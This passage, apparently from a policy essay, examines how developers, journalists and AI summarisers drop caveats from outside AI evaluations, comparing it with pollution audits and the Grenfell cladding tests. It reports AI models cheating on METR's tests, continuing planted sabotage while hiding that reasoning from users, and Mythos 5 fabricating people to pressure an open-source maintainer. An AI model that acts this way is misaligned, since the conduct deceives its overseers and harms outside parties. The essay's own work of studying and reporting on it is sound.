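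The phrase isn't tied to a scale either. Anthropic complains in the same post that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it proposes to score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Readers would have learned something definite from a CAISI finding in those terms, such as how much effort its testers had spent without finding a serious jailbreak.

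The praise also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already got past. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It argues that Amazon's technique reached only this safety margin. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company worries far more about a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and wrote that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

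On that account, the safeguards could be very strong against the worst attacks and still fail against minor ones. Anthropic acknowledged that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks and that it expected people to find some. A security specialist who reads the whole post will understand the praise with those limits in mind, but a manager who sees only the sentence about CAISI will probably think the US government has approved the product.

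The praise was especially valuable to Anthropic at that moment. Earlier in June, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration had publicly blamed the company for the controls, which came from CAISI's parent agency, the Commerce Department. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* credited the claim to Anthropic but reported that CAISI's researchers had "described" the new safeguards as extraordinarily strong, which made their agreement with the claim read as their own words. CAISI's predecessor could put a disclaimer on the first page of its 2024 joint report with UK AISI, but CAISI has no chance to add one when a developer reports its opinion in half a sentence.

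OpenAI handled METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol more carefully. In the system card, OpenAI labels the passage as its own summary and links to the full report. The summary itself includes the most important technical caveat, which is that Sol cheated unusually often and METR therefore did not regard the time-horizon result as a robust measurement.

Still, the two texts leave different impressions. OpenAI left out all three of METR's estimates, so its readers cannot see how much the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. OpenAI also suggested a fairly benign cause, that better instruction-following and training for persistence can lead a model to keep pursuing a task outside its intended limits. That may be right. METR offered a different partial explanation, that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

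OpenAI also changed the grounds for METR's conclusion slightly. METR cited benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities as its grounds for concluding that Sol could not fully automate AI research. According to OpenAI's summary, METR considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting". This omits the trend and makes the incident reports, which METR discussed in connection with the model's behaviour, appear to support a conclusion about its abilities. A reader of the summary would think that METR had more direct evidence about those abilities than it did.

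The summary's largest omission is the note on independence, where METR said that OpenAI had to approve its text and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The summary also omits METR's concern that later models might learn to hide their misbehaviour. But OpenAI left out some praise too, since METR had called the detection and reporting of Sol's misbehaviour a reassuring sign about the company's safety practices. The pattern looks more like ordinary compression than an attempt to hide bad news.

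OpenAI's summaries of the other two testers' results support the kinder reading, because they include findings that a company seeking only endorsements would have left out. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI placed Sol partway through an act of sabotage, the model actively continued in about 1% of cases, and in 76% of those it kept its reasoning about sabotage out of what it told the user. OpenAI also reports that Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but warns that the awareness may only have become harder to see.

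Much of this care is missing from the front of the card, where OpenAI lists the six most important things to know. The list does not name METR, UK AISI or Apollo. It mentions "external testers" in a point about how intensively OpenAI tested its safeguards, so someone who reads only the list learns that outsiders took part but not what they concluded.

An earlier case is HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants through recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it announced that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments and publicised an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. HireVue quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

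Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and disputed this use of it in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). Engler wrote that the auditors had looked at one narrow use of the software and had not examined facial analysis, which had attracted much of the criticism. The quoted sentence may have been fair to the assessments the auditors saw, but HireVue put it in an announcement about its hiring software in general, which made it seem to apply to the rest of the software too.

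### Why testers seldom object

A tester who thinks a developer has overstated the tester's findings could publish a correction, but testers rarely do. Some may agree with the developer's account, or think a small exaggeration isn't worth a quarrel. A confidentiality agreement may keep them from giving the details that would make a correction convincing. They also need the developer's permission to test its next model.

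METR has responded to the problem by correcting the public without accusing anyone. Its 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, blamed no company for the confusion, and its footnote about OpenAI's legal rights is similarly mild. Both help careful readers, but neither would embarrass a developer enough to change how it quotes the next report.

UK AISI has gone further and published findings that reflected badly on a model. In July 2026 it discovered that models had taken unauthorised actions against real people during its hacking tests. According to Ticong, it recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model offered harmful code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had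 deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the set-up differed from the one ordinary customers would have used.

A few weeks later, UK AISI lost its early access to Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September without the institute's tests. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute, although similar American organisations had received access. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

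The order of events could suggest that Anthropic punished the institute for its report, but it does not prove it. Anthropic had also paused some outside hacking evaluations after the incident, though learning of a containment failure would have been a good reason to do that anyway. Britain's Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

A better explanation appeared later that month, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because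 they're American companies".

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House request about Mythos 5.1 also applied to Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The inclusion of a rival's models is evidence against revenge by Anthropic as the main motive. It is still unclear why UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected American organisations. Ticong had raised this question before the request became public. Perhaps American officials had finished their own review of Mythos 5 by then, but neither they nor Anthropic has explained the difference.

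The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with the British institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

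On 23 October, less than two weeks after regaining access, UK AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The institute deserves credit for this, but the case is unusual. The incident had affected outsiders and exposed weaknesses in the institute's own security, so it could hardly have stayed silent. It could much more easily leave an over-generous sentence in a developer's announcement uncorrected.

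The dispute also shows how hard it is for a tester to predict the consequences of criticism. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of UK AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It still lost access for several weeks, for reasons nobody explained publicly at the time, and needed a minister to help get it back. A small nonprofit could not call on a minister, so its staff might reasonably decide to save their objections for something more serious than a flattering quotation.

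### Who should choose and pay the tester

Nobody has yet run an experiment on whether this dependence makes AI testers more lenient. The best evidence on the general problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when factories there could no longer choose and pay the people who measured their pollution.

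Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, much as a bond issuer pays for its own credit rating, and could switch auditors the following year. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

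The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

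This is strong evidence that a tester's incentives can change its findings, and it makes METR's refusal of company money look wise. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy together. Each may have helped, but the experiment did not isolate their effects. METR's funding policy resembles only the central payment. Developers still choose METR, and no independent team routinely repeats its tests.

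Government testers depend on developers for resources as well as permission. In its post on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide significant computing power for government testing and research. This will probably improve the tests, but a public institute could come to rely on resources that the company it tests can withdraw.

Repeat measurements may be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI tester could rerun some benchmarks if the developer gave it access to the same version of the model, but it would have no correct reading to compare with a judgement such as METR's that a model is unlikely to automate research. A lenient AI tester could also choose slightly easier tests or describe a worrying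 result more gently without falsifying anything, so an inspector who reran every test would get the same numbers.

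## How qualifications are lost when results are retold

Most people who hear about an AI evaluation read about it in a news story, a newsletter or a page of business advice, and never open the tester's report. The writers of these pieces have less space than the tester had and often less interest in the caveats. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because it is short, many outlets covered it, and METR stated the report's limits clearly.

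METR considered none of its three estimates of Sol's time horizon robust. In its notes on independence, it also warned readers about OpenAI's review and the lack of formal oversight. Sol's rate of cheating was a record only among the public models METR had tested "on our ReAct agent harness". A harness is the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions, and a different one might have produced a different rate.

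### Ten accounts of one report

Journalists mostly kept the first limit. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gave all three estimates on the day METR published them and quoted METR's sentence about robustness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* added that only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, a caveat missing from METR's report. Reporters probably included the uncertainty because it made a good story. The headline of Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* essentially restates METR's caveat in livelier words.

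Retellings tended to broaden METR's claim about cheating. Transformer ended its quotation from METR just before the words about the harness. The Decoder wrote of the highest rate "ever recorded among all publicly tested models", which would include models that METR never tested. These small edits turn a finding about Sol in one set-up into a general fact about Sol. eWeek mentioned the harness and added that the evaluation does not establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work. *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026) also mentioned the harness, but gave none of the estimates.

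Callahan also credited Apollo Research's finding about catastrophic scheming to OpenAI, and credited Apollo with OpenAI's sentence about why the model might mention testing less often. A reader relying on this account would have been wrong about which conclusion came from outside the company.

Hardly anyone repeated the note on independence, although METR put it at the top of its report. Several writers called METR independent, which is fair in financial terms, but didn't mention that OpenAI had to approve the text. 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese article, instead said that METR had struggled to publish the report under pressure from OpenAI's lawyers, though METR described no such pressure or difficulty. The article also gave a confidence interval of 5 to 11,400 hours, which combines the lower bound of one of METR's intervals with the upper bound of another.

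The advice written for businesses varied most, even on a single website. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* gave managers the good advice not to rely on benchmark scores and to try the model on their own work. It mentioned the confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's review, but treated them as a credit to OpenAI: "That transparency is worth acknowledging." It also said METR had classified Sol's behaviour as "agentic misalignment with adversarial intent" and attributed a two-sentence conclusion, in quotation marks, to METR, but neither appears in METR's report.

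Enterprise DNA described the assessment very differently in its article on the launch, *OpenAI Cleared for Broad GPT-5.6 Launch This Week*. The company said that METR had assessed the model "for the government review", a purpose that METR's report never mentions. It also said that the risks METR had flagged were not fully public, although METR had published its report on 26 June, and inferred from the government's approval that these risks must have been "within acceptable thresholds". It then presented METR's uncertain measurement as a point in the product's favour, advising buyers that review by a government agency and an independent evaluator "matters for procurement decisions in regulated industries".

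The last two accounts in the comparison are Cohen's *GPT-5.6 Can Spawn Parallel AI Agents* (2026), written for consumers, and *METR* (2026), a reference page from Tabbit, which makes an AI browser. Cohen called the range of estimates "essentially unusable as a planning figure".

| Account | Says the estimates are unreliable | Gives confidence intervals | Mentions the confidentiality agreement or OpenAI's review | Ties the cheating record to METR's harness |
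|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (system card) | Yes | No | No | Claims no record |
| Buntz | Yes | One of two | No | No |
| Transformer | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | No | No | No |
| eWeek | Yes | One of two | No | Yes |
| Callahan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tabbit | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise DNA (on the tests) | Yes | No | Yes, as a credit to OpenAI | No |
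| Enterprise DNA (on the launch) | No | No | No | Does not mention cheating |

These ten accounts are not a random sample of everything written about Sol, so the table can't show how often writers in general drop a qualification. It does show that writers can keep some qualifications far more often than others. Nine of the ten accounts kept the uncertainty and two mentioned the terms of the review, but none repeated METR's warning against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

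Tabbit did best, although it has a product to sell. Its page follows a fixed form, with spaces for the test conditions, the limitations and "What this does not support". A writer who has to fill in a box for limitations will probably look for some, though one page is thin evidence for that. Pages like this are also dull to read.

### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

Research on health news suggests that journalists often repeat exaggerations already present in press releases. For *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. Coders checked whether each release or story went further than the paper. For example, if a paper reported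 only that wine drinkers had higher rates of cancer, the claim that wine increases the risk of cancer counted as an exaggeration.

The releases often went further than the papers. About 40% gave readers more direct advice, 33% made stronger causal claims from correlations, and 36% made stronger claims about humans from results in animals or cells. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release had not. For advice the figures were 58% and 17%, and for claims about humans they were 86% and 10%.

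The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may oversell it to reporters as well. The study also measured exaggeration against the papers, some of which were surely exaggerated already.

Press officers may leave out caveats because they fear that reporters will lose interest. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues tested whether caveats reduce coverage, using 996 press releases, including some from leading journals. Only about one release in seven had a caveat where one would have been relevant. When a release included a caveat, the odds of a caveat in the news were nearly ten times higher, and the researchers found no loss of coverage.

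Some evidence suggests that press release writers can improve. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that causal overstatements fell from 28% of releases on correlational research in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first of these studies attracted wide attention. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the drop may have had other causes.

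A developer's launch announcement works much like a press release, so these results are a reason to care about how developers summarise outside tests. Reporters had no CAISI report to compare with Anthropic's claim about its safeguards. With Sol, they could read METR's own account, and most described the uncertainty well. METR's opening note on independence was just as easy to find, but most left it out, perhaps because they thought it was a formality. Putting a caveat in the source seems to help, but writers still decide which caveats to include.

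### Repetition by people and machines

A claim can also gain authority just because people repeat it. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg published a study in the *BMJ* of one such claim, which held that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of patients with a rare muscle disease. He mapped the 675 citations among all 242 English-language papers on the subject in the PubMed database.

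Ten early papers had reported relevant experiments. Four supported the claim and six weakened it, but those four received 94% of the later citations to the ten. Many later papers repeated the claim without adding any data. Some authors cited a paper that had only proposed a hypothesis as though it had established a fact, and later authors could then cite them. Greenberg found the same distortions in applications for government research grants. No one had to lie for this to happen, because each author could point to a real reference.

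Greenberg chose a claim that had gone wrong, so the study shows how this can happen, not how often. Something similar may have begun on a very small scale with Sol. METR reached its estimate of more than 270 hours by counting the cheating it *detected* as success. Enterprise DNA wrote that the figure applies if "some undetected cheating" counts as success, and Cohen later wrote "if you count undetected cheating as a success". This makes no sense, because METR could not have reclassified attempts it had never noticed. Nothing shows that one writer copied the other, and both may have used a third source. Still, a later writer who found the claim in two places would have some reason to believe it.

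Language models now do much of this summarising, and they tend to state conclusions more broadly than the original text does. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee published a study in *Royal Society Open Science* that looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten language models, comparing each with the scientific text it summarised. A typical case is a change of tense, as when "the treatment was effective in this trial" becomes "the treatment is effective", which no longer limits the claim to the trial's patients, dose and setting.

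Three of the models, including DeepSeek and GPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in human-written ones. Asking the models to be accurate seemed to make the problem worse. All ten models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The newer models in the study generally did worse than the older ones, but models have progressed so much since then that this is a weak basis for predicting how current ones would do.

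The same change is easy to find in writing about Sol. METR reported what the model did on its tasks, while The Decoder opened with "OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheats a lot." That is a natural way to start a news story, but a manager who asks a chatbot to summarise several such stories may get only that sentence back.

### Grades and rankings

In the retellings so far, writers dropped qualifications either by choice or without noticing. A grade or ranking leaves them out by design, because it is meant to let people compare things without reading about each one.

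The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gives each large developer a letter grade in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, but that was an average across the areas. It got a D for its plans for controlling very advanced AI, and no company did better in that area. The grades apply to companies, not products, and are based only on what companies have made public or chosen to tell the institute. The institute explains all this in its report, but a buyer could easily repeat the C+ without the explanation, as though it described a particular model.

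METR's time horizon has a similar problem, because people use it to rank models. In a January 2026 note, one of the original paper's main authors complained that many readers overstate the measure's precision (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but the author still saw little point in caring whether a new model beat the previous best by 10% or 20%.

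The number also doesn't show what kind of work was tested. Most of the original tasks were in software and research. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The choice of average matters too. METR combines several people's times on a task with a geometric mean, and an ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer. The author defends the measure as showing the rate of progress over several years, for which errors of this size hardly matter. This is a good defence, but it does not help someone choosing between two models this month.

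Two publications ranked Sol against other models even though METR had said that none of its estimates for Sol was robust. Transformer placed the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, shortly before quoting METR's caveat. The Decoder used the subheading "Messy data, but Mythos still leads". Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours, so it leads only if Sol's cheating counts as failure, as it does in the 11.3-hour estimate. METR's other two estimates for Sol were 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and on either of those Sol could just as well be ahead.

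### What readers remember

A reader may see every qualification and still lose track of it later. Psychologists have studied a version of this, called the "sleeper effect", since the 1940s. People read a persuasive message along with a reason to doubt it, such as news that its source is unreliable. At first the warning makes the message less persuasive. Weeks later, some of them find the message more convincing than they did at first, apparently because they have forgotten the warning or no longer connect it with the message.

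The effect proved hard to reproduce, and some researchers doubted that it existed. In 2004 Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis for *Psychological Bulletin* and found that it occurs only when both the message and the warning make a strong initial impression. The effect was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the warning came afterward.

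Some of these conditions fit AI evaluations well. Buyers and officials have good reasons to think about a test result, and METR put its warning about oversight in a footnote, after the findings. But a reader who skips the footnote can't show a sleeper effect, because that reader believes too much from the start and has no doubt to fade. The experiments also mostly used warnings that a message was untrustworthy, while METR more subtly asked readers to trust the findings but not draw broader conclusions than they support.

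The disclaimer on dietary supplements is a closer comparison. Since the 1990s, US law has let manufacturers claim that a supplement supports normal body function if the label says that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim and that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". Like the AI testers' disclaimers, this one is meant to stop people from inferring an official approval that nobody gave.

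The disclaimer on dietary supplements does not seem to work very well. In an experiment published in *Health Psychology* in 2007, Tonya Dodge and Annette Kaufman found that it had no reliable effect on how safe or effective people thought a supplement was. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research for *Health Affairs* in 2015 and put their conclusion in the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers On Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate The Intended Issues*. The 2007 experiment may have found no effect only because it was too small or because people barely glanced at the label. Shoppers have also seen this disclaimer so often that they may no longer read it, while the disclaimers on AI tests are not yet that familiar. An official reading a forty-page report is also probably more careful than a shopper reading a label.

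### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have measured how readers interpret the disclaimers on AI evaluations. METR said in 2024 that some people had mistaken it for an auditor. This shows that misreadings happen, but not how common they are or whether different wording would prevent them.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test how a disclaimer's wording and position affect what readers conclude. Researchers would write four versions of a short evaluation report with a clean result: one without a disclaimer, one with a general disclaimer in a footnote, one with the same disclaimer at the top, and one that lists at the top what the testers did not examine, such as biological weapons or the model's safeguards. They would randomly assign each reader one version, then ask whether the tester had approved the model, which dangers it had tested for, and whether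 the reader would want further tests before buying the model.

The readers should include people who buy software for companies and public bodies, because students paid for ten minutes of their time may read quite differently. If 40% of readers wrongly thought the tester had approved the model, and a good disclaimer cut this to 30%, researchers would need about 350 readers per version, a manageable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

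Some questions should cover what the report does establish. Otherwise, a disclaimer that made readers distrust the whole report would look like a success. Half of the readers in each group should also write a short summary for a colleague. A second set of people should then answer the same questions from the summaries alone, to measure how much of each disclaimer is lost in a single retelling.

The researchers should then question the original readers again a month later. If the disclaimer at the top works on the day people read it but not a month later, they are forgetting it, and a buyer would need to see it again when signing the contract. If it doesn't work even on that day, reminders won't help and testers will need different wording.

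## How laboratory test reports came to be taken for product approval

Testing laboratories have printed disclaimers on their reports for decades, so their history gives some idea of how well disclaimers work. A manufacturer sends a laboratory a sample, such as a foam board, and the laboratory tests it by a named method and reports the result. The result applies only to that board on the day of the test. It doesn't show how other boards from the factory would perform or whether the board suits a particular building.

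### The rules on laboratory reports

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires test reports to include "a statement to the effect that the results relate only to the items tested", according to PJLA's *Reporting Results* (2024), a guide from an American accreditation body. European Accreditation's *Question on Reporting* describes a laboratory that left the statement out because its report already gave the product's serial number. It answers that all test reports still need the statement.

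The standard is weaker on selective quotation. Many reports carry a statement forbidding anyone to reproduce part of them without the laboratory's consent, but the standard only notes that this statement can help keep extracts in context, and NIST (2018) recommends it without requiring it. A laboratory can therefore comply fully with the standard and still let customers quote the most favorable sentence on its own.

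Other rules guard against treating a laboratory's accreditation as approval of what it tests. UKAS's *TPS 37 Simplified test reports* (2023) aims to keep shortened reports from misleading readers about accreditation or departures from the test method. In the United States, NIST accredits laboratories through its NVLAP programme. *Referencing NVLAP accreditation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a laboratory use the NVLAP logo to announce its accreditation and to mark reports of work its accreditation covers, but gives the product's manufacturer no right to use the logo.

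NIST's rule for its own calibrations and tests is stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of results or reports* limits each result to "a particular device or specimen at the time of its test". Customers must not suggest that NIST endorses a product or use NIST's results in advertising to sell it.

These rules govern what the laboratory prints and what its customer advertises. A builder who buys the product through two other companies may never see the report or its disclaimer.

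### From a fire test to Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Most of the insulation on the outside walls was Celotex RS5000, a combustible plastic foam. The public inquiry traced how a test result for this foam became a reason to use it on the tower.

Official guidance generally kept plastic insulation off tall buildings, but Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower’s cladding system were tested* describes a way round this. A manufacturer could build a complete wall on a test rig, with cladding panels, insulation and fixings, and expose it to a large fire under a method called BS 8414. If the wall passed, builders could use the same combination. The result applied only to that combination, because a foam that survives behind one kind of panel may burn fiercely behind another.

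Celotex's rival Kingspan had already ignored this limit. According to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell’s deadly cladding*, Kingspan passed one large-scale test in 2005 and knew that the result applied only to the system tested, but still marketed its K15 insulation as suitable for high-rise buildings in all circumstances. The Inquiry found that this had created a "spurious market", which drew Celotex in as a competitor.

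Celotex renamed an existing product RS5000 and passed the test in May 2014, at its second attempt. To make sure it passed, Celotex had added two sets of fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards to the wall in critical positions, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*. BRE, the laboratory that ran the test, left the boards out of its report. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* reports that lawyers questioned BRE's tester at length about whether he had known of them. The Inquiry concluded that BRE was "complicit" in the deception.

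Celotex launched RS5000 that August. Its advertising, as quoted by the law firm Beale & Co, called RS5000 "the first PIR board to successfully test to BS 8414" (PIR is the type of foam) and "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height". Hiding the added boards was deliberate deceit, but the advertising would have misled buyers even after an honest test, because it credited a single board with the result of a whole wall. The tested wall had fibre-cement panels on the outside, while Grenfell Tower had aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, which fed the fire. Even a fair pass would therefore not have applied to the tower's wall.

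Celotex then obtained a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate saying product could be used* reports the evidence of Jonathan Roper, who worked for Celotex. He accepted that the certificate would turn a claim people might dismiss as sales talk into an "official-looking document" with great influence on building inspectors. He also accepted that this was deliberate and dishonest.

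Celotex gave the certificate to Harley Facades, the subcontractor that bought the foam for the tower. John Hoban, the council's building control officer, also saw it and signed off the finished work as compliant.

A more careful reader could have caught only part of this. BRE's report did not mention the magnesium oxide boards, so LABC, Harley and Hoban could not have learned about them from it, and there is no sign that any of them knew. The report could still have shown them that the pass covered only one particular wall, whose outer panels were different from Grenfell's. To find that out, they had to read the report or at least ask about it, but a certificate makes people feel that somebody else has already checked.

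The aluminium panels reached Grenfell Tower in much the same way. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had fire-test results from 1997 for an older product, Reynobond 160 PE. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) notes that the laboratory had expressly limited those results to the specimens tested. In July 2006 Arconic's British sales representative warned senior colleagues that the certificate based on the 1997 results did not cover the newer Reynobond 55 PE. He admitted that the company had been giving customers certificates for other products to see if that would satisfy them.

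Arconic obtained a certificate for the newer panels from the British Board of Agrément (BBA) in January 2008. In April 2014 it sent the certificate to Harley to support using the panels on Grenfell Tower, and Harley passed it on to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architects. In December 2014 a French laboratory rated the panels Class C when riveted flat and a much worse Class E when folded into "cassettes", the form the builders used on the tower. According to Housing Today, Arconic did not tell the BBA about these ratings.

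The Grenfell Tower Inquiry wrote that certificates like these had become "a powerful marketing tool". Celotex and Arconic knew what their tests did not cover. The contractors and architects probably did not, and their failure was more ordinary. They may have been careless, but they relied on a document that a respectable body had issued for that purpose.

### NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST is the main tester of face recognition AI. It has tested the technology since 2000, and nobody has accused it of helping to rig anything. Companies send in their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs and publishes the error rates. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) does not allow anonymous entries, so companies cannot hide poor results.

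NIST runs two main kinds of test. In a one-to-one test, the algorithm checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In a one-to-many test, it searches for a face in a database, as the police do. In both, the algorithm gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer true matches but produces more false ones.

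Facial recognition test results depend on the threshold, the size of the database and the quality of the photographs. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that nobody can state an algorithm's accuracy as a single percentage. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), on airport use, warns that its estimates may differ from accuracy in operation, where cameras and surroundings vary. Grother also lists "use of legacy algorithm" as a risk in a recent set of slides, because algorithms improve regularly and a customer may still be running an old one.

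NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that naming a product does not imply that NIST recommends it or that it is the best available for the purpose.

Companies still advertise the results. In August 2026 IDEMIA reported first place in every mugshot search scenario, including one with 12 million identities, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). IDEMIA's claim is fairly informative because it specifies the test. In 2019 Cognitec said its results confirmed the "solid market position" of its technology, although NIST had measured error rates rather than market position, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*.

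Both announcements seem to conflict with NIST's rule against using its results to sell products, since a company has few other reasons to announce that it came first. But NIST wrote the rule largely for calibration customers, and it is unclear how far it applies to a software company's press release. Companies have announced their rankings despite the rule.

### The National Physical Laboratory's study

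London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test how their own facial recognition system, NEC's NeoFace V4, performed on the street. Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*.

The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, with some police cadets. They walked past police cameras among the crowds at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff in the summer of 2022. NPL later ran the recordings against a watchlist of about 178,000 police photographs. This was roughly 20 times larger than any list the police had used, because false matches are too rare to study with a small one. NPL then scaled the results down to watchlists of realistic size.

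At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised people on the list 89% of the time. With a list of 10,000 faces, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000, or about six people on a day when 35,000 walk past. Lowering the threshold to 0.56 raised the recognition rate to 94% but roughly quadrupled the rate of false alerts.

The finding on bias depends on the same threshold. At 0.64 there were no false matches, so there was no difference between groups. At 0.56 the system falsely matched 33 volunteers, 22 of whom were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29% of the walks past the cameras. NPL found this difference statistically significant and recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible.

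At a threshold of 0.6, the evidence is weaker than the word "equitable" suggests. The system falsely matched only seven volunteers, of whom four were Asian, three were Black and none were White. NPL reported no statistically significant difference between groups, and it counted any system without one as equitable. A small sample therefore makes a system more likely to be counted as equitable, because real differences are harder to detect.

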